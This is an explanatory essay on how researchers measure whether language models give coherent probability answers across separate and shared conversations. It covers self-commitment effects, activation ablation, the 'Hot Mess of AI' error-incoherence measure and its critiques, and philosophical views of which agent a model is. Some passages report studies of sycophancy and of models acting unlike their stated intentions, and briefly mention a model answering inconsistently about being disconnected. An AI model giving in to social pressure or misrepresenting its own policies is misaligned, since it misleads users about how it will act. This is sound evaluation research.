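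The contrast exaggerates the incoherence in the separate conversations, because the team counted any deviation as a violation. Suppose a perfectly coherent model answers in whole percentages, and its answers vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. Its separate answers to a question and its negation would fail to add up to exactly 100 about 94 percent of the time. In a shared conversation, it could avoid nearly all of these violations by subtracting its first answer from 100.

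Filbry's team suggests that answers are incoherent between conversations because the model lacks a persistent common representation, not because it can't apply simple rules of probability. The low rates of incoherence in the shared conversations support the claim that it can apply those rules. They are weaker evidence that it lacks a common representation, because a model with a stable estimate and noisy answers could produce the same results.

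At least one of the team's question pairs may also not be exact opposites. One question is whether Elon Musk will be removed as Tesla's chief executive before 2027, and the other is whether he will still be chief executive on January 1, 2027. If he resigned voluntarily, the answer to both would arguably be No. A forecaster who allowed for this would score worse than a model that subtracted its first answer from 100% without reading the questions closely.

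Andrews and Sarkar's experiment has a better control. Their 14 events about a stock's next daily return include, for example, a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, and a fall of any size. They compared asking about each event separately with three other arrangements:

| Questions in one prompt | Effect on the trader's guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| An event and its complement | Significantly lower |
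| Two events that overlap or exclude each other, but aren't complements | Significantly higher |
| All 14 events | Nearly zero, about what rounding would produce |

Putting two questions in one prompt therefore doesn't by itself make the answers more coherent. It helped when the questions were complements and hurt when they were more loosely related. Sampling noise can't explain much of this, because 95 percent of the model's answers to the separate questions were identical in all five runs.

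Complement pairs didn't remove all the incoherence, and a simple example shows how some can survive. Suppose the model gives these answers in three prompts:

| Event | Probability | Complement |
|---|---|---|
| A fall of more than one standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A smaller fall | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| A fall of any size | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each pair of answers adds up to 1, but the probabilities of the two kinds of fall add up to 0.56 instead of 0.50. Seeing one answer helps the model make the next one consistent with it, but doesn't help it stay consistent with answers in other conversations.

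Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, used questions about dice so they could check the answers against known probabilities. One question was how likely eight rolls of a ten-sided die were to add up to more than 15. When they asked Gemma-2-9B for the probabilities of 480 such events and their complements in separate prompts, the sum of each pair differed from 1 by 0.14 on average. When they put each event and its complement in one prompt, the average difference was practically zero, and the mean squared error against the known probabilities fell from 0.093 to 0.07.

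Subtracting one answer from 1 to get the other wouldn't by itself explain the gain in accuracy. If the probability of an event is 0.6 and a model answers 0.7, subtracting gives 0.3 for the complement, which is also wrong by 0.1. Besides showing both questions, the joint prompt let Gemma reason before answering, while the separate prompts asked only for an intuitive number. The reasoning could have improved both accuracy and coherence. Separate prompts that also allowed reasoning would show how much of the improvement came from seeing both questions.

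Zhu and colleagues also made the separate answers coherent by dividing each one by the total of its pair. This reduced the average miss to 0.002 but did not significantly change the mean squared error, which was 0.101 afterward. Making two answers add up to 1 therefore doesn't by itself make either one more accurate.

A forecasting system can keep the advantages of both formats by asking separately first. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a method that generates a group of related questions, forecasts each one independently, and then reconciles the forecasts jointly, using the reasoning behind them as well as the probabilities. The paper reports that both consistency and accuracy improved. Because the method keeps the original forecasts, a researcher can also measure how inconsistent they were before reconciliation.

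### One word that changes the next answer

A model's earlier answer can affect a later one even when no rule requires it to. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this effect, called self-commitment, in 22 open-weight models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The questions concerned 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. For chess, they included whether it is a sport, a game or physically demanding. Six questions on each subject, with every pair asked in both orders, gave 3,600 ordered pairs.

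Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and then asked the second question. The two conversations differed in exactly one token, so nothing else could explain a change in the second answer. Armstrong calls the size of this change the coupling:

κ = ln[P(Yes)/P(No)] after "Yes" − ln[P(Yes)/P(No)] after "No"

For example, if a model says yes to the second question with probability 0.6 after a first answer of "Yes" and 0.5 after "No", the coupling is ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.5/0.5), or about 0.41. A positive coupling means that the model is more likely to say yes to the second question after "Yes" than after "No", and a negative coupling means that it is less likely to.

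Changing the first answer moved the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the remaining one, the small Qwen3-0.6B. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions), fewer than half of the pairs had a positive coupling, meaning a tendency to repeat the first answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, only 19 percent did. All three base models, which hadn't had this further training, had mostly positive couplings.

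A negative coupling may be reasonable, since chess is perhaps less likely to be mainly a hobby if it is a sport. But the direction of the coupling can also depend on the system prompt, which has nothing to do with chess. With a system prompt to answer as a survey respondent, one version of Qwen3-4B had a positive coupling in 12 percent of the pairs. With a prompt describing a helpful assistant, it had one in 81 percent.

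This could make a model look more or less coherent than it is when the test uses complementary questions. A coherent model that answers "Yes" to a statement must answer "No" to its negation, so a model that tends to reverse its last answer would look coherent and one that tends to repeat it would look incoherent, largely regardless of what either had concluded.

Armstrong also looked for the source of the effect inside the models. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Armstrong compared these lists at the first answer when it was "Yes" and when it was "No", and averaged the differences over many questions. This gives a single direction, a particular pattern of change in the numbers. To ablate the direction is to erase what varies along it:

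h → h − (h·u − m)u

Here h is the list of numbers, u is the direction with its length set to 1, h·u measures how far h extends along u, and m is the average of that measurement in ordinary text. For example, if h is (4, 7), u is (1, 0) and m is 1, the result is (1, 7). The first number changes to its average value and the second stays the same.

Ablating this direction across a band of layers left at most 15 percent of the coupling in any of the instruction-tuned models, while ablating a random direction left at least 75 percent. Most of the effect therefore seems to travel through a general signal that the model said yes or no, whatever the question was. Whether this signal pushed the next answer up or down depended mainly on the second question. Logically, it should depend on both questions, since "Yes, it's a sport" and "Yes, it's a hobby" have different implications for whether chess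 is physically demanding.

A researcher could use ablation to ask a second question in the same conversation while removing most of the first answer's influence. But ablation requires access to the model's internals, and it can change answers even when a question is asked alone. Even with a refinement that spared the first token of the text, Qwen3-1.7B kept only 60 percent of its answers to single questions, although most of the instruction-tuned models kept at least 90 percent. Armstrong also tested only yes-or-no questions with inserted answers, so the results may not apply to probabilities that a model generates itself.

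### Does a model do what it said it would?

Shared conversations can also make a model's behaviour appear to match its description of itself. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires about how they intended to act, then tasks that measured risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy (here, giving in to social pressure), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. For each model, they varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and tested whether settings that produced stronger stated intentions or attitudes also produced more of the matching behaviour.

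| Task | Correlation in the same session | Correlation in separate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The link for sycophancy disappeared when the models could no longer see the questionnaire, while most of the link for honesty remained. The drop for risk-taking wasn't statistically significant. The negative figures for implicit bias mean that models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more of it.

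With the tasks pooled, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation in separate sessions. Claude 4.5 Haiku's correlation fell from 0.75 in the same session to 0.65 in separate sessions, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Qwen 235B's correlation, one of the highest in the same session, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

For sycophancy, mainly the behaviour changed. The models' questionnaire answers correlated at 0.59 between the two kinds of session, but their behaviour correlated at −0.02. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had primed the behaviour. This needn't be self-commitment, because the models saw the questions as well as their own answers. The questionnaires came in versions that described opposite policies, and a model might have adopted the policy it had just read about. Armstrong's design rules this out for yes-or-no questions by changing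 only the answer.

The team also gave a model the same character description in both sessions, which provides some shared context without revealing the earlier answers. This generally made the questionnaire answers more consistent between sessions, but it didn't restore the link between those answers and behaviour in any model that had lost it. For sycophancy, the correlation was only 0.09.

These results concern intentions and behaviour, not complementary questions. A person can intend to stand firm and then give in without violating the laws of probability. A correlation also shows only that two measures rise and fall together, so a model that always overstated its honesty by the same amount could still have a correlation of 1. The separate sessions used matching system prompts, so part of the correlation that remained for honesty could come from those prompts influencing both the questionnaire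 and the task.

### Four possible outcomes

Asking the same questions in both formats gives four possible outcomes. In this table, "clash" means that the residual is larger than noise can explain. Checking this requires repeated answers in both formats.

| Separate conversations | Shared conversation | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | The model probably has one stable estimate, as long as its answers also depend on the facts |
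| Clash | Agree | The model can apply the rule when it sees both questions, but its estimate or its reading of the questions may change between conversations |
| Clash | Clash | The model's judgments probably conflict, or it can't apply the rule |
| Agree | Clash | Something in the shared context disturbs the second answer |

Giving consistent answers is harder in separate conversations, because the model can't see its first answer and subtract it from 1. Potash's seven models typically came close to doing this for simple complements, so asking both questions in one conversation would leave little inconsistency to correct. If a model's answers are consistent in both formats, the main alternative to real coherence is that it follows an uninformative rule, such as always answering 0.5.

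The results of the three direct comparisons come closest to a pattern in which answers clash in separate conversations but agree in shared ones. This pattern is the hardest to interpret because it would arise if the model read "launch" in two ways, if it formed a new estimate each time, or if it had fixed but contradictory estimates and got one answer from the other by subtraction when it could.

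When the answers clash in both formats, a changing interpretation is a less likely explanation, because the model could have made its second answer consistent with its first in the shared conversation. The researcher still has to check that the questions are exact opposites, because a faulty pair, such as the one about landing on Mars, could leave a residual in both formats.

Self-commitment could easily cause the last outcome. Suppose a model gives 0.70 for X and 0.30 for its negation in separate conversations. When both questions are asked in one conversation, the model can see its earlier answer of 0.70 and might shift its next answer towards it, giving 0.45 for the negation and a total of 1.15. Its answers from separate conversations would then be better evidence of its judgment than those from the single conversation.

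### Controls for a shared conversation

Asking the questions in both orders, as in the subtraction example, is the simplest control. In the sequential format, it also provides the separate-conversation test without extra conversations, because the first answer in each conversation can't depend on the second question. With 100 conversations in each order, a researcher gets 200 pairs of answers and 100 independent first answers to each question.

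Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, examines a rule that human surveys approximately satisfy: when two yes-or-no questions are asked in both orders, the two answers should match equally often in either order. A model that repeated its first answer would satisfy this rule, so satisfying it doesn't show how the model arrived at its answers. Changing which label stood for which answer also altered several results. Kang recommends swapping the labels and checking whether the answers are already so close to always "yes" or always "no" that an order effect could not appear.

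Unrelated filler turns help separate the effect of the first question from the effect of a longer conversation. A researcher can ask about the negation of X after a question about X in some conversations, and after a question about rainfall in Peru in others. If the second answer shifts equally in both cases, the relation between the questions isn't the cause. Putting filler between the two questions can also show whether the first answer's influence fades with distance. But no filler is guaranteed to be neutral. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, even a remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning made the forecasts significantly less coherent. Using several different fillers is therefore safer than relying on one.

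A planted first answer tests for subtraction directly. The researcher writes a probability for X into the model's turn, as Armstrong did with "Yes" and "No", and then asks about the negation. If a is the planted probability and b₀ is what the model says about the negation in a separate conversation, a simple description of the second answer is:

b = λ(1 − a) + (1 − λ)b₀

The weight λ is 1 for a model that only subtracts and 0 for a model that ignores the planted answer. Suppose the model answers 0.58 after a planted answer of 0.3, and 0.22 after a planted answer of 0.9. Raising the planted answer by 0.6 lowered the model's answer by 0.36, so λ is 0.36/0.6, or 0.6. None of the three direct comparisons used planted answers, so they can't show how much of the agreement came from subtraction.

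A large λ may be rational. An agent that finds its own earlier estimate might reasonably assume it had good grounds for it, just as a person might trust a figure in their own notes. The model may also treat a planted estimate of 0.9 as a mistake if it would normally give a low probability, so planted numbers should stay within the range of answers it actually gives.

A researcher can also give both questions the same context without including either answer. The model first writes out its interpretation of the event, including the deadline it assumes and the evidence it treats as important, but gives no probability. The researcher then makes two copies of this conversation and asks for the probability of X in one and of not-X in the other. Both answers follow the same interpretation, and neither can be calculated by subtracting the other from 1. If the two probabilities still don't add up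 to 1 on average across many such openings, different interpretations are a poor explanation, so conflicting estimates are more likely. The opening must not imply a probability, because a phrase such as "about twice as likely as not" would let the model work out both answers from the text.

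## Does variation between samples itself count as incoherence?

Potash and others subtract sampling noise before judging whether a model is coherent. By that standard, a model whose answers for X and its negation average 0.56 and 0.44 is coherent no matter how widely its individual answers vary, even though users see only those individual answers.

### What noise costs

Chawla and colleagues point out that "a user only receives one sampled response", so a model can look stable in aggregate while individual users get very different answers. For example, a model might tell nine users out of ten to get a second opinion before an operation and tell the tenth not to bother. The tenth user gets bad advice even though the model's most common answer is sensible.

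Noise can also cost money. Suppose a company posts a model's single answers as prices for $1 tickets on X and on its negation. The average answers add up to 1, but each answer has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A normal quantity is √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations from its mean on average, so the typical distance between the total price and $1 is:

0.05 × √2 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.056

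A trader who sees both prices can sell the company both tickets when the prices add up to more than $1 and buy both when they add up to less. She makes an average of 5.6 cents per pair without risk.

However, she has to see the prices before she decides whether to buy or sell. If she had to decide in advance, her average profit would be zero. Against a model that always answered 0.62 and 0.50, she could decide once and make 12 cents every time.

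The company can also protect itself more easily against noise. If it posted the average of 25 answers to each question, the trader's profit would fall to about 1.1 cents. It could also sell tickets for 5 cents more than the model's answer and buy them for 5 cents less. Only about one pair in six would then be worth trading, and the average profit would fall to half a cent. With the same margin, she would still make 2 cents on every pair from the model that always answered 0.62 and 0.50.

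### Incoherence as a share of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, count variation as incoherence by definition. They want to know whether an AI system that fails will consistently pursue the wrong goal or will act in ways that serve no goal at all. To measure this, they ask a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

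The bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and the variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. The team calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors cancel out in the average.

This share can rise while the variance falls. Suppose the correct answer is yes, so a perfect forecaster would give it a probability of 1:

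| | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Larger model | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50% |

The larger model has a quarter of the variance and a tenth of the error, but it is more incoherent by this measure because its bias has fallen faster than its variance.

Error-incoherence is almost the opposite of persistent incoherence, as the formula shows when applied to the sum of a model's answers for X and its negation, which should be 1. If a model always answers 0.62 and 0.50, the sum has a bias of 0.12 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. If a model's answers are noisy but add up to 1 on average, the sum has no bias, so its error-incoherence is 1, however small the noise.

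### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele's team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge exams, software repair, and questions about AI safety. The team collected at least 30 answers to each question.

The clearest finding is that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that a model reasoned about for longer. Because models also tend to reason longer about harder questions, the team then compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

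*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short, plausible argument may support only one or two of the options in a question, while longer arguments can support more of them. If so, answers that follow long reasoning would vary more whichever model wrote them.

Other results from Hägele's team also cast doubt on length as the cause. When the team raised the models' reasoning budgets in their settings, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore indicate that the model found several answers plausible on that attempt, rather than cause its answers to vary.

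The results for model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions, but the same or higher on the hardest ones. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM notes that error-incoherence fell with size in four of Gemma 3's five groups of questions.

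Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replies that two of its three settings show a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. But neither of those two measures variation between samples of a language model. One was a survey in which five people ranked 60 entities, including animals, companies and AI models, by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence.

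In the other experiment, the team trained tiny models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The models ran at temperature zero, so the variance came from 4,096 different starting points, not from repeated answers to one prompt. For ordinary language models, the evidence on the effect of size comes from the exams, where the direction of the effect depends on how difficult the questions are.

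### Objections to the measure

Graham and colleagues argue that the rise on the hardest exam questions comes largely from how the team calculates error-incoherence. Each answer in those experiments was a single letter. The main formula gives the chosen letter a probability of almost 1 and each of the others 10⁻¹², then takes the geometric mean of these probabilities over all the answers. Because this mean multiplies the tiny numbers together, the most common letter usually ends up with nearly all the probability. If that letter is correct, the bias is close to zero and almost all the error counts as variance, however rarely the model gives another answer.

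If p is the share of answers that match the most common letter and g is the share that are correct, the result for one question is approximately:

error-incoherence ≈ (1 − p)/(1 − g)

Graham's team made up four sets of nine answers to a question with three options and scored them with the original code. Hägele's team also reports a version that uses squared errors and an ordinary average, and the last column shows its scores for the same answers.

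| Correct | First wrong option | Second wrong option | Main formula | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

The models in the first two rows are equally consistent, since each gives the same answer eight times out of nine. Yet the model that is usually right gets the highest incoherence score, and the one that is usually wrong gets the lowest. Using squared errors doesn't fix this, and even gives a lower incoherence score to a model that spreads its answers evenly over the three options than to one that is right eight times out of nine.

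Combining questions makes the problem worse, because a question that a model always gets wrong increases the total error but not the variance. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It always gets five of them wrong, and it makes two mistakes on each of the other five. Only 10 of its 60 mistakes depart from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is about 0.17. A larger model usually gets each question right and makes five mistakes in total. All five depart from its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is 1, although it departs from its usual answers half as often as the small model.

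Graham's team also applied four other measures to the original exam data: the entropy of the answers, how often two answers disagree, how often an answer differs from the most common one, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families.

These objections seriously weaken the finding that larger models are less coherent on hard questions. The revised paper still reports that finding, though it calls the trend on the hardest questions noisy and says the effect of size depends on the experiment. The objections weaken the finding about reasoning length less, because for that test the team asked the frontier models for a probability for each option instead of a single letter. This made the geometric mean less likely to put nearly all the probability on one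 answer.

One objection is that a very accurate model can score as highly incoherent. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth, and asked why its high error-incoherence should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein replies that the measure describes what a model's failures look like, not how often they happen. If such a model pursued a goal it wasn't trained for, he says, it would be less likely to pursue the same one across conversations. He accepts that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent.

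Another member of the team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" for what the original called "incoherence". In this narrower sense, the measure can help a researcher learn what kind of errors a model makes, but a user deciding how far to trust a single answer needs the total error.

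### Why variation might not count

One argument against counting noise as incoherence is that averaging removes it. Hägele's team averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same.

But averaging isn't always possible. As the team notes, real-world actions are often irreversible, so an AI agent that has deleted a file can't go back and average 32 attempts. The average also comes from a different system, one that holds 32 conversations and combines the results, so a coherent average doesn't make any single conversation coherent.

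A stronger argument is that a coherent agent can give varying answers when the question is ambiguous or the agent is indifferent between the options. Hägele's team shows an example in which Sonnet 4, asked about being disconnected, switches between two options on almost every attempt. The team chose it as one of the most variable cases in the data. The same variance could arise if the model has conflicting attitudes to being disconnected, reads the question in two ways, or has no preference.

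Answers can also vary without disagreeing. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele's team converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measured how spread out the embeddings were. Graham's team used embeddings to check its judge. Grouping 20 answers by the similarity of their embeddings gave 6.3 groups on average, while sorting them with the judge, which separated only incompatible positions, gave 1.5. The number of embedding groups depends on how similar two embeddings must be to count as a match, but the gap suggests that much of the spread in embeddings can come from differences that aren't contradictions.

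A model might give X a probability of 0.62 in one conversation and 0.55 in another. These answers contradict each other if each is taken as an exact degree of belief, but not if both are rough ways of saying that X is somewhat more likely than not. A forecaster could defend both answers by explaining that she meant about 0.6, but she couldn't explain 0.9 and 0.2 that way.

### Who is contradicting whom?

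Two answers contradict each other, rather than merely disagree, only if they belong to the same agent. The model's weights are an obvious candidate for that agent, since they are all that two separate conversations share. If we're testing the weights, it makes sense to compare the model's average answers to the two questions. "Incoherent" then means those averages don't add up to 1, which one pair of answers can't show.

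But we can't expect the weights to be coherent across all prompts. The same weights can produce an optimist's forecast or a pessimist's, depending on which the prompt asks for, just as a novelist can write characters who disagree. A test of the weights therefore has to use prompts that ask for the model's own view. Such a test assumes the model has a character of its own.

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses the game of twenty questions to show that the character a language model plays may not be fully settled. A person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a model can answer without having chosen one. When the user gives up and asks what the object was, the model can name anything that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits.

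For example, if the model has said that the object is smaller than a shoebox and belongs in a kitchen, it might say "spoon" in one sample and "teacup" in another. Each version of the game is internally consistent. The two answers contradict each other only if the model had chosen an object at the start.

Shanahan also describes conversational agents as role-playing "a whole distribution of characters" at once. On this view, the model may have had no estimate for X until it wrote 0.62, and the 0.50 in the other conversation may belong to a different character. "Incoherent" would then describe a single character that contradicts itself, such as a player who says the object is smaller than a shoebox and then names a piano.

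However, companies train their assistants to play one character in every conversation. A character can have some definite traits and leave others open. Readers know that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, but the stories don't specify his blood type. If we are testing the trained character, answers are incoherent when they disagree about something the character is supposed to hold constant, such as who it is or whether drunk driving is safe.

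Training probably doesn't directly determine what probability the character gives X, so 0.62 and 0.50 may both be consistent with the character. But a careful forecaster with the same evidence in both conversations should reach roughly the same estimate. Large, frequent differences would therefore count against a model that is supposed to be a careful forecaster, even if the average of its answers was reasonable.

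Whether a model has a stable character at all is an empirical question. In an early test, *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024), Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma gave GPT-3 the same personality questionnaire in several languages. Its average agreeableness score, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 6.13 in English and 3.17 in Spanish. They concluded that such models don't develop a consistent core personality. Differences between the translations could explain part of the gap, and GPT-3 is now several generations old. In a more recent test, Graham found stable self-descriptions in ordinary models but not in some narrowly finetuned ones.

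The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with a website's shopping cart. Many computers around the world may run the cart, but the customer deals with a single cart that persists.

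On Chalmers's view, the 0.62 and the 0.50 come from two different entities, so they are a disagreement like Ann and Bob's. A model would be incoherent only if it gave both answers within one conversation. Studies that use separate conversations would then measure how well entities with the same weights agree, which still matters to anyone who consults more than one of them.

The view is harder to apply when a user regenerates an answer. The "spoon" and "teacup" versions of the game have the same history up to the last reply, so it isn't obvious whether one entity or two gave the final answers.

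The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo suggest a way to attribute conflicting answers to one agent. They study fragmented belief in people and describe a person's state of mind by listing what information is available to that person in different circumstances. For example, someone's PIN may be available to her when she types it at a cash machine but not when she tries to say it aloud.

For the opening case, the list would have two entries, 0.62 when the question is whether X will happen and 0.50 when it is whether X won't. Both entries belong to one agent, and "incoherent" means that they don't fit together. This description suits the imaginary model with fixed estimates. It suits sampling noise less well, because the answer changes even when the prompt is identical. Each entry would have to be a range or a probability distribution instead of a single number.

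### Dividing the agent until nothing conflicts

If we may divide a model into as many agents as we like, we can make any set of answers coherent by attributing each answer to a different agent. We could attribute the 0.62 to an optimist and the 0.50 to a pessimist, for example. Since a single answer can't contradict itself, no model would ever count as incoherent. Neither would any person, because we could treat a witness who changed his story as two witnesses.

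A researcher can prevent this by deciding where one agent ends and another begins before seeing the answers. The division can be by conversation, by system prompt, or by an interpretation that the model states in advance. "The conversations in which the model was optimistic" isn't a legitimate division if the only sign of optimism is the high answer that the optimism is supposed to explain.

A useful division should also predict new answers. If some conversations involve an optimist, those with a high answer for X should also have high answers to other questions on which an optimist and a pessimist would differ. If the answers to such questions aren't correlated across conversations, positing an optimist explains nothing. But a correlation wouldn't prove that the optimist exists, because self-commitment could also produce one.

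Chawla's team tests its own division by using it to make predictions. The team calls a language model a "parliament of thoughts", a collection of perspectives that together produce each answer, though it claims only that models behave as if this were true. But some models also had several orderings of cities by population, so a division can fit a model's answers without identifying separate agents, each with a coherent point of view.

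The purpose of a test also limits how finely it makes sense to divide a model. The company that posts the ticket prices has to honor both, so the trader makes her 5.6 cents whether the prices came from one agent or two. The company therefore needs the whole service to be coherent. Someone who uses a model for one long conversation may care only whether that conversation is coherent.

By contrast, a claim that a model has a particular goal usually applies to all its conversations, so conflicting goals in different samples are evidence against the claim even if each conversation is coherent on its own.
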